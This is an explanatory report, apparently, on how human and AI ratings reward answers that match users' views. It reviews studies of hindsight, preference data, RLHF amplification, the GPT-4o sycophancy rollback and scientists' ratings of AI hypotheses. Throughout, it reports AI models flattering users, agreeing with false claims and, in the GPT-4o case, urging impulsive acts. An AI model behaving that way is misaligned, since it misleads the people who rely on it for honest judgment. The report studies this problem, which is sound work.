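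Some of these errors probably came from relying on writing style rather than from lost memories. The test showed the sentences but not the original ideas, and 58% of participants said they had used style as a clue. Someone who recognised her own style would naturally assume the idea was hers too. The same clue could mislead people outside the laboratory. If the researcher writes the chatbot's suggestion in her notebook in her own words, she may later remember it as her own suspicion. But if the suspicion was hers and the chatbot wrote three polished paragraphs about it, she may credit the chatbot with the idea.

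In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, a week passed before people gave their answers, but studies of choice blindness suggest that people can lose track of their own judgments within seconds. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph before asking people to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they defended a choice they hadn't made, and some gave reasons that applied only to the rejected face.

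If ratings of AI answers work the same way, a user could fluently explain why she preferred an answer she had ranked second. Her explanation would be poor evidence of why she had liked the other one. A half-formed suspicion may be even easier to replace than a choice, because she has no definite earlier choice to compare the replacement with. But she may care far more about what is wrong with her experiment than about which stranger's face is more attractive, which might make her more likely to notice the change.

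### Which ratings rise and which fall

If the researcher feels that she already had the idea, she may rate the suggestion higher on one question and lower on another. She will probably be more confident that the suggestion is true, because the idea is easy to take in and she believes that she and the AI reached it separately.

Suppose that she would have given contamination a 20% chance before reading the answer, and that the chatbot's detailed argument justifies raising this to 50%. Hindsight leads her to remember her earlier estimate as 30%. If she treats that figure as her independent opinion and applies the chatbot's argument to it, she ends up 63% sure. A ten-point error in her memory has made her 13 points too confident, because she has counted part of the chatbot's argument twice.

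But she is likely to understate the AI's contribution when asked about it. If she thinks she already suspected contamination, she will say that the chatbot told her nothing new, even if she would never have thought of it alone. Zindulka and colleagues cite evidence that people also tend to give an AI less credit than a human writer, which would add to the error. Someone who really had suspected contamination could correctly give the same answer.

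Her opinion of the AI's ability could rise or fall. Participants in Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment thought more highly of a model that agreed with them. But a suggestion that seems obvious in hindsight may make the AI seem less clever, since she thinks anyone could have made it. Her response to "How insightful was this answer?" is even harder to predict, because she may take the question to be about truth, novelty or how satisfying the answer was to read.

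The timing of the question may also matter. In Laukkonen and colleagues' second experiment, the effect of an aha moment seemed to disappear within ten seconds, while people in the Nixon study had distorted memories months later. If the same is true of chatbot answers, an immediate rating should reflect more of the excitement of recognizing an idea than a later rating would. A month later, the researcher may still believe that her samples were contaminated, but falsely remember working it out herself.

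## Do user ratings reward agreement, and what does training do with them?

User ratings reward agreement, though the effect is modest and much of it occurs when the user is right. In experiments, people give higher ratings to an AI that takes their side than to one that opposes them. In preference data, people are somewhat more likely to choose the more agreeable answer. Training can turn a small preference like this into a large change in a model's behavior.

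Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions that users revealed in the conversation. None of the studies below measured the effect of matching users' unstated ideas. The mathematics of reward models suggests that much of this effect cancels out, except when most users have the same idea or the answer is broad enough to match everyone's.

### The first evidence from preference data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined whether crowdworkers preferred answers that agreed with the user. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature raises an answer's chance of being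 picked when the other features are equal.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases or preferences were more likely to win, and this match was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

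GPT-4 had labelled users' stated and implied beliefs separately, but the researchers could not reliably estimate the effect of matching each kind, so they reported one combined effect. Their result therefore doesn't show whether people reward agreement with a belief they only implied as much as agreement with one they stated.

The same team tested whether people would choose a persuasive falsehood over the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, a good argument had probably fooled them. The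 experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much people enjoy seeing their own views confirmed.

A reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but the agreeing answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The apparent preference for agreement may therefore be partly a preference for answers that give reasons.

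### How people rate an AI that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which a total of 2,405 people rated the answers they were given. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from an online forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

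Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in the live chats and in one of the two imagined-conflict experiments, and about 15% higher in the other. These differences were 0.46 to 0.90 points on the seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, and those in the live chats said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The other half of the participants faced an AI that condemned what they had done, which is harsher than an ordinary second opinion. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. The 9% is therefore the difference between approval and disapproval, and it could reflect a reward for agreement, a penalty for criticism, or both.

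It is also unclear how many participants saw the sycophantic answer as matching their own view. In the imagined conflicts, the researchers prepared the answers in advance, so participants' private views could not have influenced them. But nobody recorded what participants thought of the conflict before they read the answer, and someone who thought the character had behaved badly would have agreed with the critical answer instead. In the live chats, people told the AI their side of the story, so any match was cued by what they said.

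Participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. They seem to have taken its approval as an independent judgment, although the researchers had instructed it to approve of whatever the user had done.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included a comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, a chatbot with no special instructions. Naveed and Fain also made three other versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one was mildly sycophantic, and one agreed with the user even at the expense of the facts. In one study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, and then rated that version on five-point scales.

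The table compares these ratings with how often each version still gave the right answer on a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer.

| Version | Right answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
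| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least and trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary chatbot. They did not reliably prefer either sycophantic version to the ordinary chatbot, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough. On tests where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the ordinary chatbot matched it in 72% to 80% of cases.

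If ratings generally follow this pattern, they would discourage developers from making a model blunter than today's chatbots but give them little reason to make it more flattering. The study had only about 50 people per version, though, so it could have missed a small advantage for flattery.

Participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the test with right answers, so they did not knowingly choose falsehoods. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to agree, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

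In their second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ reliably between versions. The emails may have been too easy to write for good feedback to make a difference, but the result is a reason to doubt that people get more help from an AI they approve of more.

### When the user is right

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their preferences learn to agree. To test whether people do prefer agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model grade answers to users' claims in three sets of preference data. The model scored how far each answer endorsed or challenged the claim, and also whether the claim was valid, to account for whether the user deserved the agreement.

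The datasets differ in who chose the better answers. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who played the part of the user. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. To capture diverse values, Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to choose among four answers.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
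| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the most common result was a tie. Where the answers differed, people in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment the figure was 52%, which is close to no preference.

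In HH-RLHF, the margin was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Sharma and colleagues had found in the same dataset that matching the user's beliefs predicted preference. Part of that effect may therefore come from people correctly preferring answers that confirmed true claims. The study's regression adjusted for truthfulness, but relied on GPT-4 to judge it.

In Chatbot Arena, when a user made a moral claim that the grader considered invalid, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a bigger margin than for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the answer that pushed back. The preference for undeserved agreement therefore seems to depend on who is choosing and in what role, rather than being inherent in human feedback.

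One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. Someone who asks whether she was right to read her partner's messages also votes on the reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that preference data will favour agreement most strongly when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. They suggest that a rater might favour an agreeable answer because she wants to support the user, whatever she thinks herself, or because the answer matches her own belief. The second reason requires her to share the user's view, which someone rating answers to her own prompt nearly always does.

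They have not tested the conjecture, and the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it. For example, as the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

The margins also don't isolate the effect of agreement. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also write better or know more. A margin of 23.4 points could partly reflect these advantages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on any of the datasets. They suggest that even deserved agreement might cause trouble in training, because a reward model trained on answers that agree with users mostly when the users are right could learn to reward agreement in general.

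### What the data cannot show

All these studies code what users said. Shapira and colleagues define agreement as endorsing the stance that a user's message reveals, whether stated or implied by tone. But the researcher with the surprising result asked a neutral question and kept her suspicion to herself.

Analysts can adjust for many other biases in ratings. If they think people favour long answers, for example, they can count the words in each answer and correct for length. They can't correct for a user's unstated suspicion, because it isn't in the prompt, the answer or the rating. It might appear only in her next message. If she replies "that's what I thought", the answer may have matched her suspicion, but the remark could also be hindsight.

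Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's ratings but isn't available to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The reward model has no information about users' incomes, so it learns to score answers about the grant lower for everyone, and poorer students hear less about money they need.

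An unstated idea is hidden context in the same sense. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a related distinction between bias from the rater's own state and agreement with a belief the user has expressed.

### A worked example

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference in quality between two answers into the chance that a person prefers one of them. Adding a bonus for matching the user's idea gives:

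P(prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(quality gap + match bonus))

The quality gap is A's quality minus B's. The bonus is positive if only A contains the user's idea, negative if only B does, and zero if both or neither do.

Suppose answer A names contamination and answer B doesn't. A is worse by 0.3, but the match is worth 0.7 to the researcher, which gives A a net advantage of 0.4. She therefore prefers A 60% of the time. Without the match, she would prefer it 43% of the time.

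The 0.7 is invented and may be too high. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the answer that agreed more with the user won about 59% of the time, which implies a bonus of about 0.36 if the answers were otherwise equally good. But that bonus is for agreeing with what users said, and nobody knows whether the bonus for matching an unstated idea is larger or smaller.

Suppose that many users ask the same neutral question, and that 60% of them privately favour idea X while 40% favour idea Y. They compare two equally good answers, one proposing X and the other Y. Users who favour X choose the first answer 67% of the time, and users who favour Y choose it 33% of the time, so X wins only 53% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on the questions, answers and choices, but not the users' private ideas, will score X higher by 0.13 instead of 0.7. If users were evenly divided, it would score the two answers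 equally.

Cues remove this protection. If users who favour X write "could it be X?" and users who favour Y write "could it be Y?", the answer that matches the hint wins 67% of the time in both groups. The reward model can then learn to give the full bonus of 0.7 to any answer that matches the user's hint. The same applies to cues in files or stored memories, provided the reward model also receives them as input.

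The cancellation also depends on users having different ideas. If 90% of them privately favour X, it wins 63% of comparisons and the reward model gives it an advantage of 0.55, most of the full bonus. Contamination may well be an idea that most users share. Ratings could then teach a model to overrate the most common guess, even without any flattery.

The cancellation does not apply to an answer that fits every user's idea. A third answer could be just as good as the other two and cover both X and Y, either by listing them or by being vague enough for users to read either idea into it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there is hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Here the broad answer beats the other two 58% of the time on average, compared with 48%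 for X and 43% for Y, so it ranks first.

The broad answer could be almost 0.3 worse than the X answer and still win half of their comparisons. This assumes that people value a match in a list or a vague remark as highly as an answer that commits to their idea, which probably overstates the value of such a match. But if they value it at all, ratings will push models somewhat toward long lists and vague remarks of the "unmeasured moderator" kind.

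### How training enlarges a preference

Shapira and colleagues analyse the effects of training a language model to score well with a reward model. In the idealised version of the standard method, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × reward gap), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

If a model starts out giving the X and Y answers equally often, training with a β of 1 makes it give each answer as often as users preferred it. For the unstated ideas in the example, that means X 53% of the time. With a β of 5, it gives X 66% of the time, although only 60% of users favoured X in the first place. When the prompts contain cues, the gap is 0.7, and with the same β the model goes from giving the idea the user hinted at 50% of the time to 97%.

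Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears if the original model almost never agrees with the false claim. This protects users less as training gets stronger. With a gap of 0.7, a model that originally agrees 1% of the time would agree 2% of the time after training with a β of 1, but 25% of the time with a β of 5.

Training discourages agreement with a user's mistakes when the reward model favours corrections. To find out how often reward models favour each kind of answer, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections received the higher average score for most questions, but agreement did for roughly 30% to 40%.

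The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they chose from, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and the less often it agreed on the others.

This may help explain a mixed result from Sharma and colleagues. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or agree with their wrong answers. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work the user liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy.

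### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

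OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

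This is fairly good evidence that ratings can make a deployed model more sycophantic, but we can't tell from it how much they contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

User approval influenced both the model's training and OpenAI's decision to release it. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the users' reaction. If people overrate an AI that agrees with them, a trial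 based on their approval has the same bias as the training and will not catch a model that has learned to agree too much.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), from another team that runs public chatbots, later reported more specific problems with thumbs-up ratings. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions agreed closely with their main reward model, but the developers concluded that they were unsafe to train on directly, and now use them only as an extra score when choosing among candidate answers.

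The problem came partly from timing. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots thank them and wish them a good night, so the prediction model learned to favour pleasantries. Users may have clicked because the conversation was over, not to reward the flattery.

Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to click it after the final answer. If a chatbot first asked the researcher what she already suspected, it could focus its answer on the possibilities she had missed, but she probably wouldn't rate the question. A chatbot that listed contamination among five causes in its first reply would get a thumbs-up for that reply.

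The prediction models also gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation. If the researcher had already written "yes, exactly what I suspected", such a model might predict a thumbs-up for whatever came next, good or bad.

### When an AI does the rating

Developers can avoid some of these problems by having another AI score the answers against a written rubric. The AI judge has no private suspicion about the researcher's samples, and it doesn't get tired or click only at the end. But the rubric itself can reward agreement.

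Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric included an instruction for the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They then gave every copy the same messages, many of which contained claims that a good answer would challenge. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on the opposites. This gap of 2.95 percentage points had grown steadily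 from 0.34 points at step 10. For all 20 values, the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at nearly 6 points.

A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%, so a rubric that emphasised a value raised the score by only about 2 points. The researchers had also picked values because they were likely to produce the effect. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that such rubrics usually do.

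A model can learn to agree too much even if nobody enjoyed being agreed with, so a sycophantic model does not prove that its human raters were biased.

### Raters who check first

A more obvious remedy is to have people check an answer before they rate it, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, found that checking can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

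The researchers paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

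GPT-4 was right about 75% of the questions. After their research, participants who had the list of research questions got 73% right and those who didn't got 74%, so on average they were no more accurate than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after online research even when the answer was wrong, although less than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support. Finding no mistake does support an answer, but only to the extent that the search was likely to expose one. People who judged this evidence correctly would, on average, have become less sure of the wrong answers, because their searches would sometimes have found the mistake. These participants became more sure, which suggests that they overestimated how likely they were to find an error in an unfamiliar field.

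GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and some of those may have been unusually hard to check. Experts working in their own field might do much better.

Recchia and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, but the belief participants confirmed was the AI's answer, not an idea of their own. The researchers recorded what participants thought before they saw GPT-4's answer, but did not report whether participants checked less carefully or became more confident when it agreed with their first guess. A researcher who already suspects contamination would have two reasons to check the chatbot's answer less carefully, because it would be her own idea as well as the AI's.

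## Do scientists favour AI hypotheses that resemble their own?

In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists were more willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more likely to be true and easier to test, but less novel. Scientists often have good reasons to believe the hypotheses they chose to study, so this preference may not be bias. Older experiments on peer review suggest that experts favour results that fit their views but can be harsher on work close to their own field.

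### How the survey worked

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. They used an AI model to extract the authors' hypotheses from each paper, along with the puzzle it addressed and some background. They gave 26 models only the background and the puzzle, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the authors had proposed.

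The researchers invited 112,101 authors to rate five of these AI hypotheses for their own paper. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them gave the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They were similar to the authors who didn't reply in career length, citations and previous work with AI, but they may have had different opinions of AI.

The puzzle could have given away the authors' idea. Suppose the psychologist who suspects that sleep explains her conflicting memory studies had written a paper about them. If the puzzle read "does poor sleep weaken the exercise?", nearly every model would propose sleep. To catch such leaks, the researchers used software that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated sentences to 1 for identical ones. They had GPT-4.1 rephrase 1,000 of the authors' hypotheses in 20 ways each, and a threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rephrasings.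 They discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence that scored above 0.82 against the authors' hypotheses.

This detector catches restatements but can miss hints. Two graduate students read 300 of the remaining puzzles, each with its background. One judged that 92% gave no clue to the authors' hypotheses, and the other 82%. Nearly all the rest were phrased as goals, such as how to clear tumour cells that survive chemotherapy. Such phrasing suggests the direction of the answer but not the mechanism. Most matches in the survey were therefore probably independent, with some weakly prompted by hints.

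The survey asked the authors to check the extracted versions of their own hypotheses before they rated the AI's. The study therefore tested ideas that people had recorded and just reread, rather than unstated ones. Hindsight is an unlikely explanation for the matches, since the authors' ideas clearly came first. But rereading them may have made any resemblance easier to notice than it would be in ordinary use.

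### The effect of resemblance

The researchers used the same software to score how closely each AI hypothesis resembled the author's own. They then compared each author's ratings with that author's average, which accounts for some authors rating everything highly. Comparing authors with one another could have created a false link between resemblance and ratings if generous raters happened to receive hypotheses similar to their own.

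The results are coefficients per unit of similarity, the difference between an unrelated hypothesis and an identical one. Hypotheses about the same puzzle will rarely differ by that much, so the table also shows the change for smaller steps. A rise of 0.3, for example from 0.5 to 0.8, would bring a hypothesis close to the level at which the leak detector treats it as a rephrasing.

| Rating | Scale | Per unit of similarity | For a rise of 0.1 | For a rise of 0.3 |
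|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | 1–9 | +3.42 | +0.34 | +1.03 |
| Feasibility | 1–9 | +2.29 | +0.23 | +0.69 |
| Novelty | 1–9 | −3.15 | −0.32 | −0.95 |
| Willingness to pursue | 1–7 | +1.28 | +0.13 | +0.38 |

The figures for willingness leave out the part of the relationship that works through the other three ratings. With that part included, a rise of 0.1 in similarity goes with about 0.23 points more willingness. Willingness rises even though novelty falls, because authors cared more about probability than novelty. An extra point for probability went with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for novelty.

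Bao and colleagues call resemblance the strongest single correlate of willingness, but that ranking depends on the units, because a full unit of similarity is a far bigger step than one point on a nine-point scale. A 0.1 rise in similarity has about the same direct association with willingness as a 0.4-point rise in the probability rating, which is noticeable but not dominant.

If the authors overrated familiar hypotheses, they did so at most for probability, feasibility and appeal. They may have underrated the novelty of those hypotheses. The survey defined novelty as going beyond the background and puzzle, and the researchers had tried to keep the authors' hypotheses out of both. An AI hypothesis identical to the author's could therefore count as highly novel, but an author who had worked on the idea for years might have rated it lower because it was no longer new to her.

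The similarity score is also crude. "Sleep strengthens the effect" and "sleep weakens the effect" would probably score as very similar, although they contradict each other. Hypotheses that stay on topic will also tend to score higher, and authors may prefer them because they are on topic. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis of willingness with software designed for scientific papers, then subtracted the content that hypotheses shared with the puzzle. Resemblance still predicted willingness, but less clearly, with a coefficient about 6 times its standard error, compared with 11 times before the subtraction. Staying on topic may explain some of the preference, but probably not all of it.

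### Is this bias?

Authors presumably chose their hypotheses because these seemed more likely than the alternatives. Many had also tested them by the time of the survey. If the psychologist's data supported her idea about sleep, she had evidence for any AI hypothesis that resembled it, and she knew from experience that it was testable. Rating it higher would then be reasonable.

If the nine-point probability scale runs evenly from 0% to 100%, a rise of 0.3 in similarity adds about 13 percentage points to the judged chance that a hypothesis is true. The scientists weren't overrating the more similar hypotheses if these turn out to be true 13 points more often than the others, but all 13 points are a mistake if they turn out to be true no more often. The survey has no outcome data, so somebody would have to carry out the studies to find out which is closer to the truth.

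AI judges had no stake in the authors' ideas, so their ratings provide an outside check, though a weak one. Bao and colleagues asked two models to rate the human and AI hypotheses for 5,000 papers, using only each paper's background and puzzle. The models rated the authors' own hypotheses only 2% to 4% higher than the AI ones for feasibility and probability, a difference that could be chance. They also rated the authors' hypotheses as less novel. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave them an average score of 6.2 and gave the AI ones 7.3. These results suggest that hypotheses like the authors' may deserve some of their lower novelty ratings, but they don't support the higher probability ratings. However, the AI judges couldn't see the authors' data, and in the main survey AI ratings agreed poorly with experts' ratings, with no correlation above 0.35.

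Willingness to pursue a hypothesis is even harder to interpret. Some of the extra willingness to pursue similar ideas may be practical, since a laboratory that already has the right mice or instruments can follow them up more easily. The feasibility ratings don't account for this, because they covered whether a hypothesis was testable in principle, not whether the author's own laboratory could test it. Willingness can also vary separately from judged quality. The most-cited scientists were 0.16 points less willing to pursue AI hypotheses than the least-cited, although the two groups' ratings of those hypotheses didn't differ reliably.

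The authors also knew that the hypotheses came from an AI. If this lowered all of an author's ratings equally, it would not affect the researchers' comparisons between them. But someone who distrusts AI might believe its suggestion only when she already has her own reasons to, which would make her favour familiar ideas more than if they came from a human colleague. The instructions also said that some hypotheses might be rephrased from the author's own paper, so an author who saw a close match might have given it a low novelty rating because she thought it was her own hypothesis reworded.

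### Reviewers and results that fit their views

The survey could not vary whether a hypothesis fitted an author's views while keeping everything else the same. An older experiment, Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977), came closer. Mahoney sent versions of a fictitious paper to 75 reviewers, and 67 returned a review. The paper examined whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it once the rewards stop. The reviewers worked with a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and most behaviourists denied that rewards had this effect.

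The introduction and methods were identical in every version. In one version the results supported the behaviourist view, and in another Mahoney reversed them by swapping the data of two groups of children. A third version had no results. The ratings below run from 0 to 6.

| | Supportive results | Contrary results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
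| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Reviewers who noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The error was an accident. The paper said the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. A reviewer with good reasons for her view might reasonably search harder for mistakes when a result contradicts it, but that doesn't excuse missing the same mistake in a paper she agrees with.

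Reviewers who saw no results recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw supportive ones, so contrary results seem to have lowered recommendations more than supportive results raised them. Similarly, authors may be too hard on unfamiliar AI hypotheses rather than too generous to familiar ones, and comparing the two can't show which.

Mahoney inferred the reviewers' opinions from their journal rather than asking them, and each version went to only about 15 people. A paper that fit the reviewers' views also wasn't always accepted. Two other groups read ambiguous results and generally rejected the paper, even when its discussion section favoured behaviourism.

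Reviewers may also prefer positive results whatever their own views. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals. They read papers that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, found fewer errors in it and rated its methods more highly. A preference for positive results can't fully explain Mahoney's results, because the contrary version also reported a clear difference between the groups. But reviewers may still have preferred a finding in which a treatment worked.

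The size of such biases is also uncertain. According to Discover magazine, earlier experiments on bias in peer review generally found larger effects than a later one whose researchers had registered their plans in advance.

### Reviewers and proposals close to their own field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that experts gave lower scores to proposals in their own field, which suggests that they don't simply favour whatever is close to their own work. The researchers ran a real grant competition at an American medical school for research on hormone-related diseases. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 faculty members, who scored their likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

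The researchers measured how close a proposal was to an evaluator's expertise by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. Evaluators with the closest expertise gave scores about one point lower than those with the most distant. This is a large effect, given that scores typically varied by 1.7 points after the researchers adjusted for how harsh each evaluator was and how strong each proposal was.

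Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's faults. Rivalry seems a less likely explanation, because evaluators weren't disproportionately harsh on the closest proposals. Nobody knew the proposals' true quality, so the lower scores could have been more accurate or too severe. The researchers also discuss a contrasting study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, in which proposals that cited committee members were more likely to win funding. But those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals openly.

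These results don't contradict the survey of AI hypotheses, because working in the same field is different from having the same idea. A proposal about sleep and memory would be close to the psychologist's field even if it argued that sleep makes no difference. The authors surveyed by Bao and colleagues all rated hypotheses about a puzzle they knew well, so the survey compared familiar ideas with unfamiliar ones among people with similar expertise. An expert could judge most suggestions in her field strictly and still be lenient towards the one she already believed.

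### Training AI on scientists' ratings

A preference for familiar ideas could also narrow what scientists study, because the models already leave out some kinds of idea. In 90.6% of cases where authors had predicted no effect, none of the models proposed a no-effect hypothesis. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models' tendency to omit such hypotheses and scientists' preference for familiar ones reinforce each other.

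This preference could also affect how AI is trained. Bao and colleagues used the ratings to train a reward model that predicts which of two hypotheses an author will rate higher for novelty, feasibility or probability. The model was given the author's own hypotheses, whereas an ordinary reward model isn't given the user's private idea. It could therefore learn that each author tends to rate hypotheses like her own as more probable. In biology, it predicted the probability preferences correctly 67% of the time, compared with 55% across all fields for the best general-purpose reward model. The researchers didn't report how much of this success came from resemblance.

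If developers trained an AI to score well only on this model's predictions of probability, it might learn to offer scientists their own hypotheses in new words. Training it on the novelty score as well would discourage this, because scientists rated familiar hypotheses as less novel.

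## How reliable are researchers' reports of what AI contributed?

Researchers can usually tell whether an AI produced an idea, especially if they have their own written version to compare it with. Their reports of how much the idea added, or how much time it saved, are less reliable, because they have to imagine how the work would have gone without the AI. They can also leave out details that made the result less striking when they retell the story later.

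In the best-known case, Google's Co-Scientist system matched an unpublished discovery at Imperial College London. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, who led the laboratory work, have described the episode in detail, including the parts that went badly, so their account can be compared with the popular version.

### A question with a secret answer

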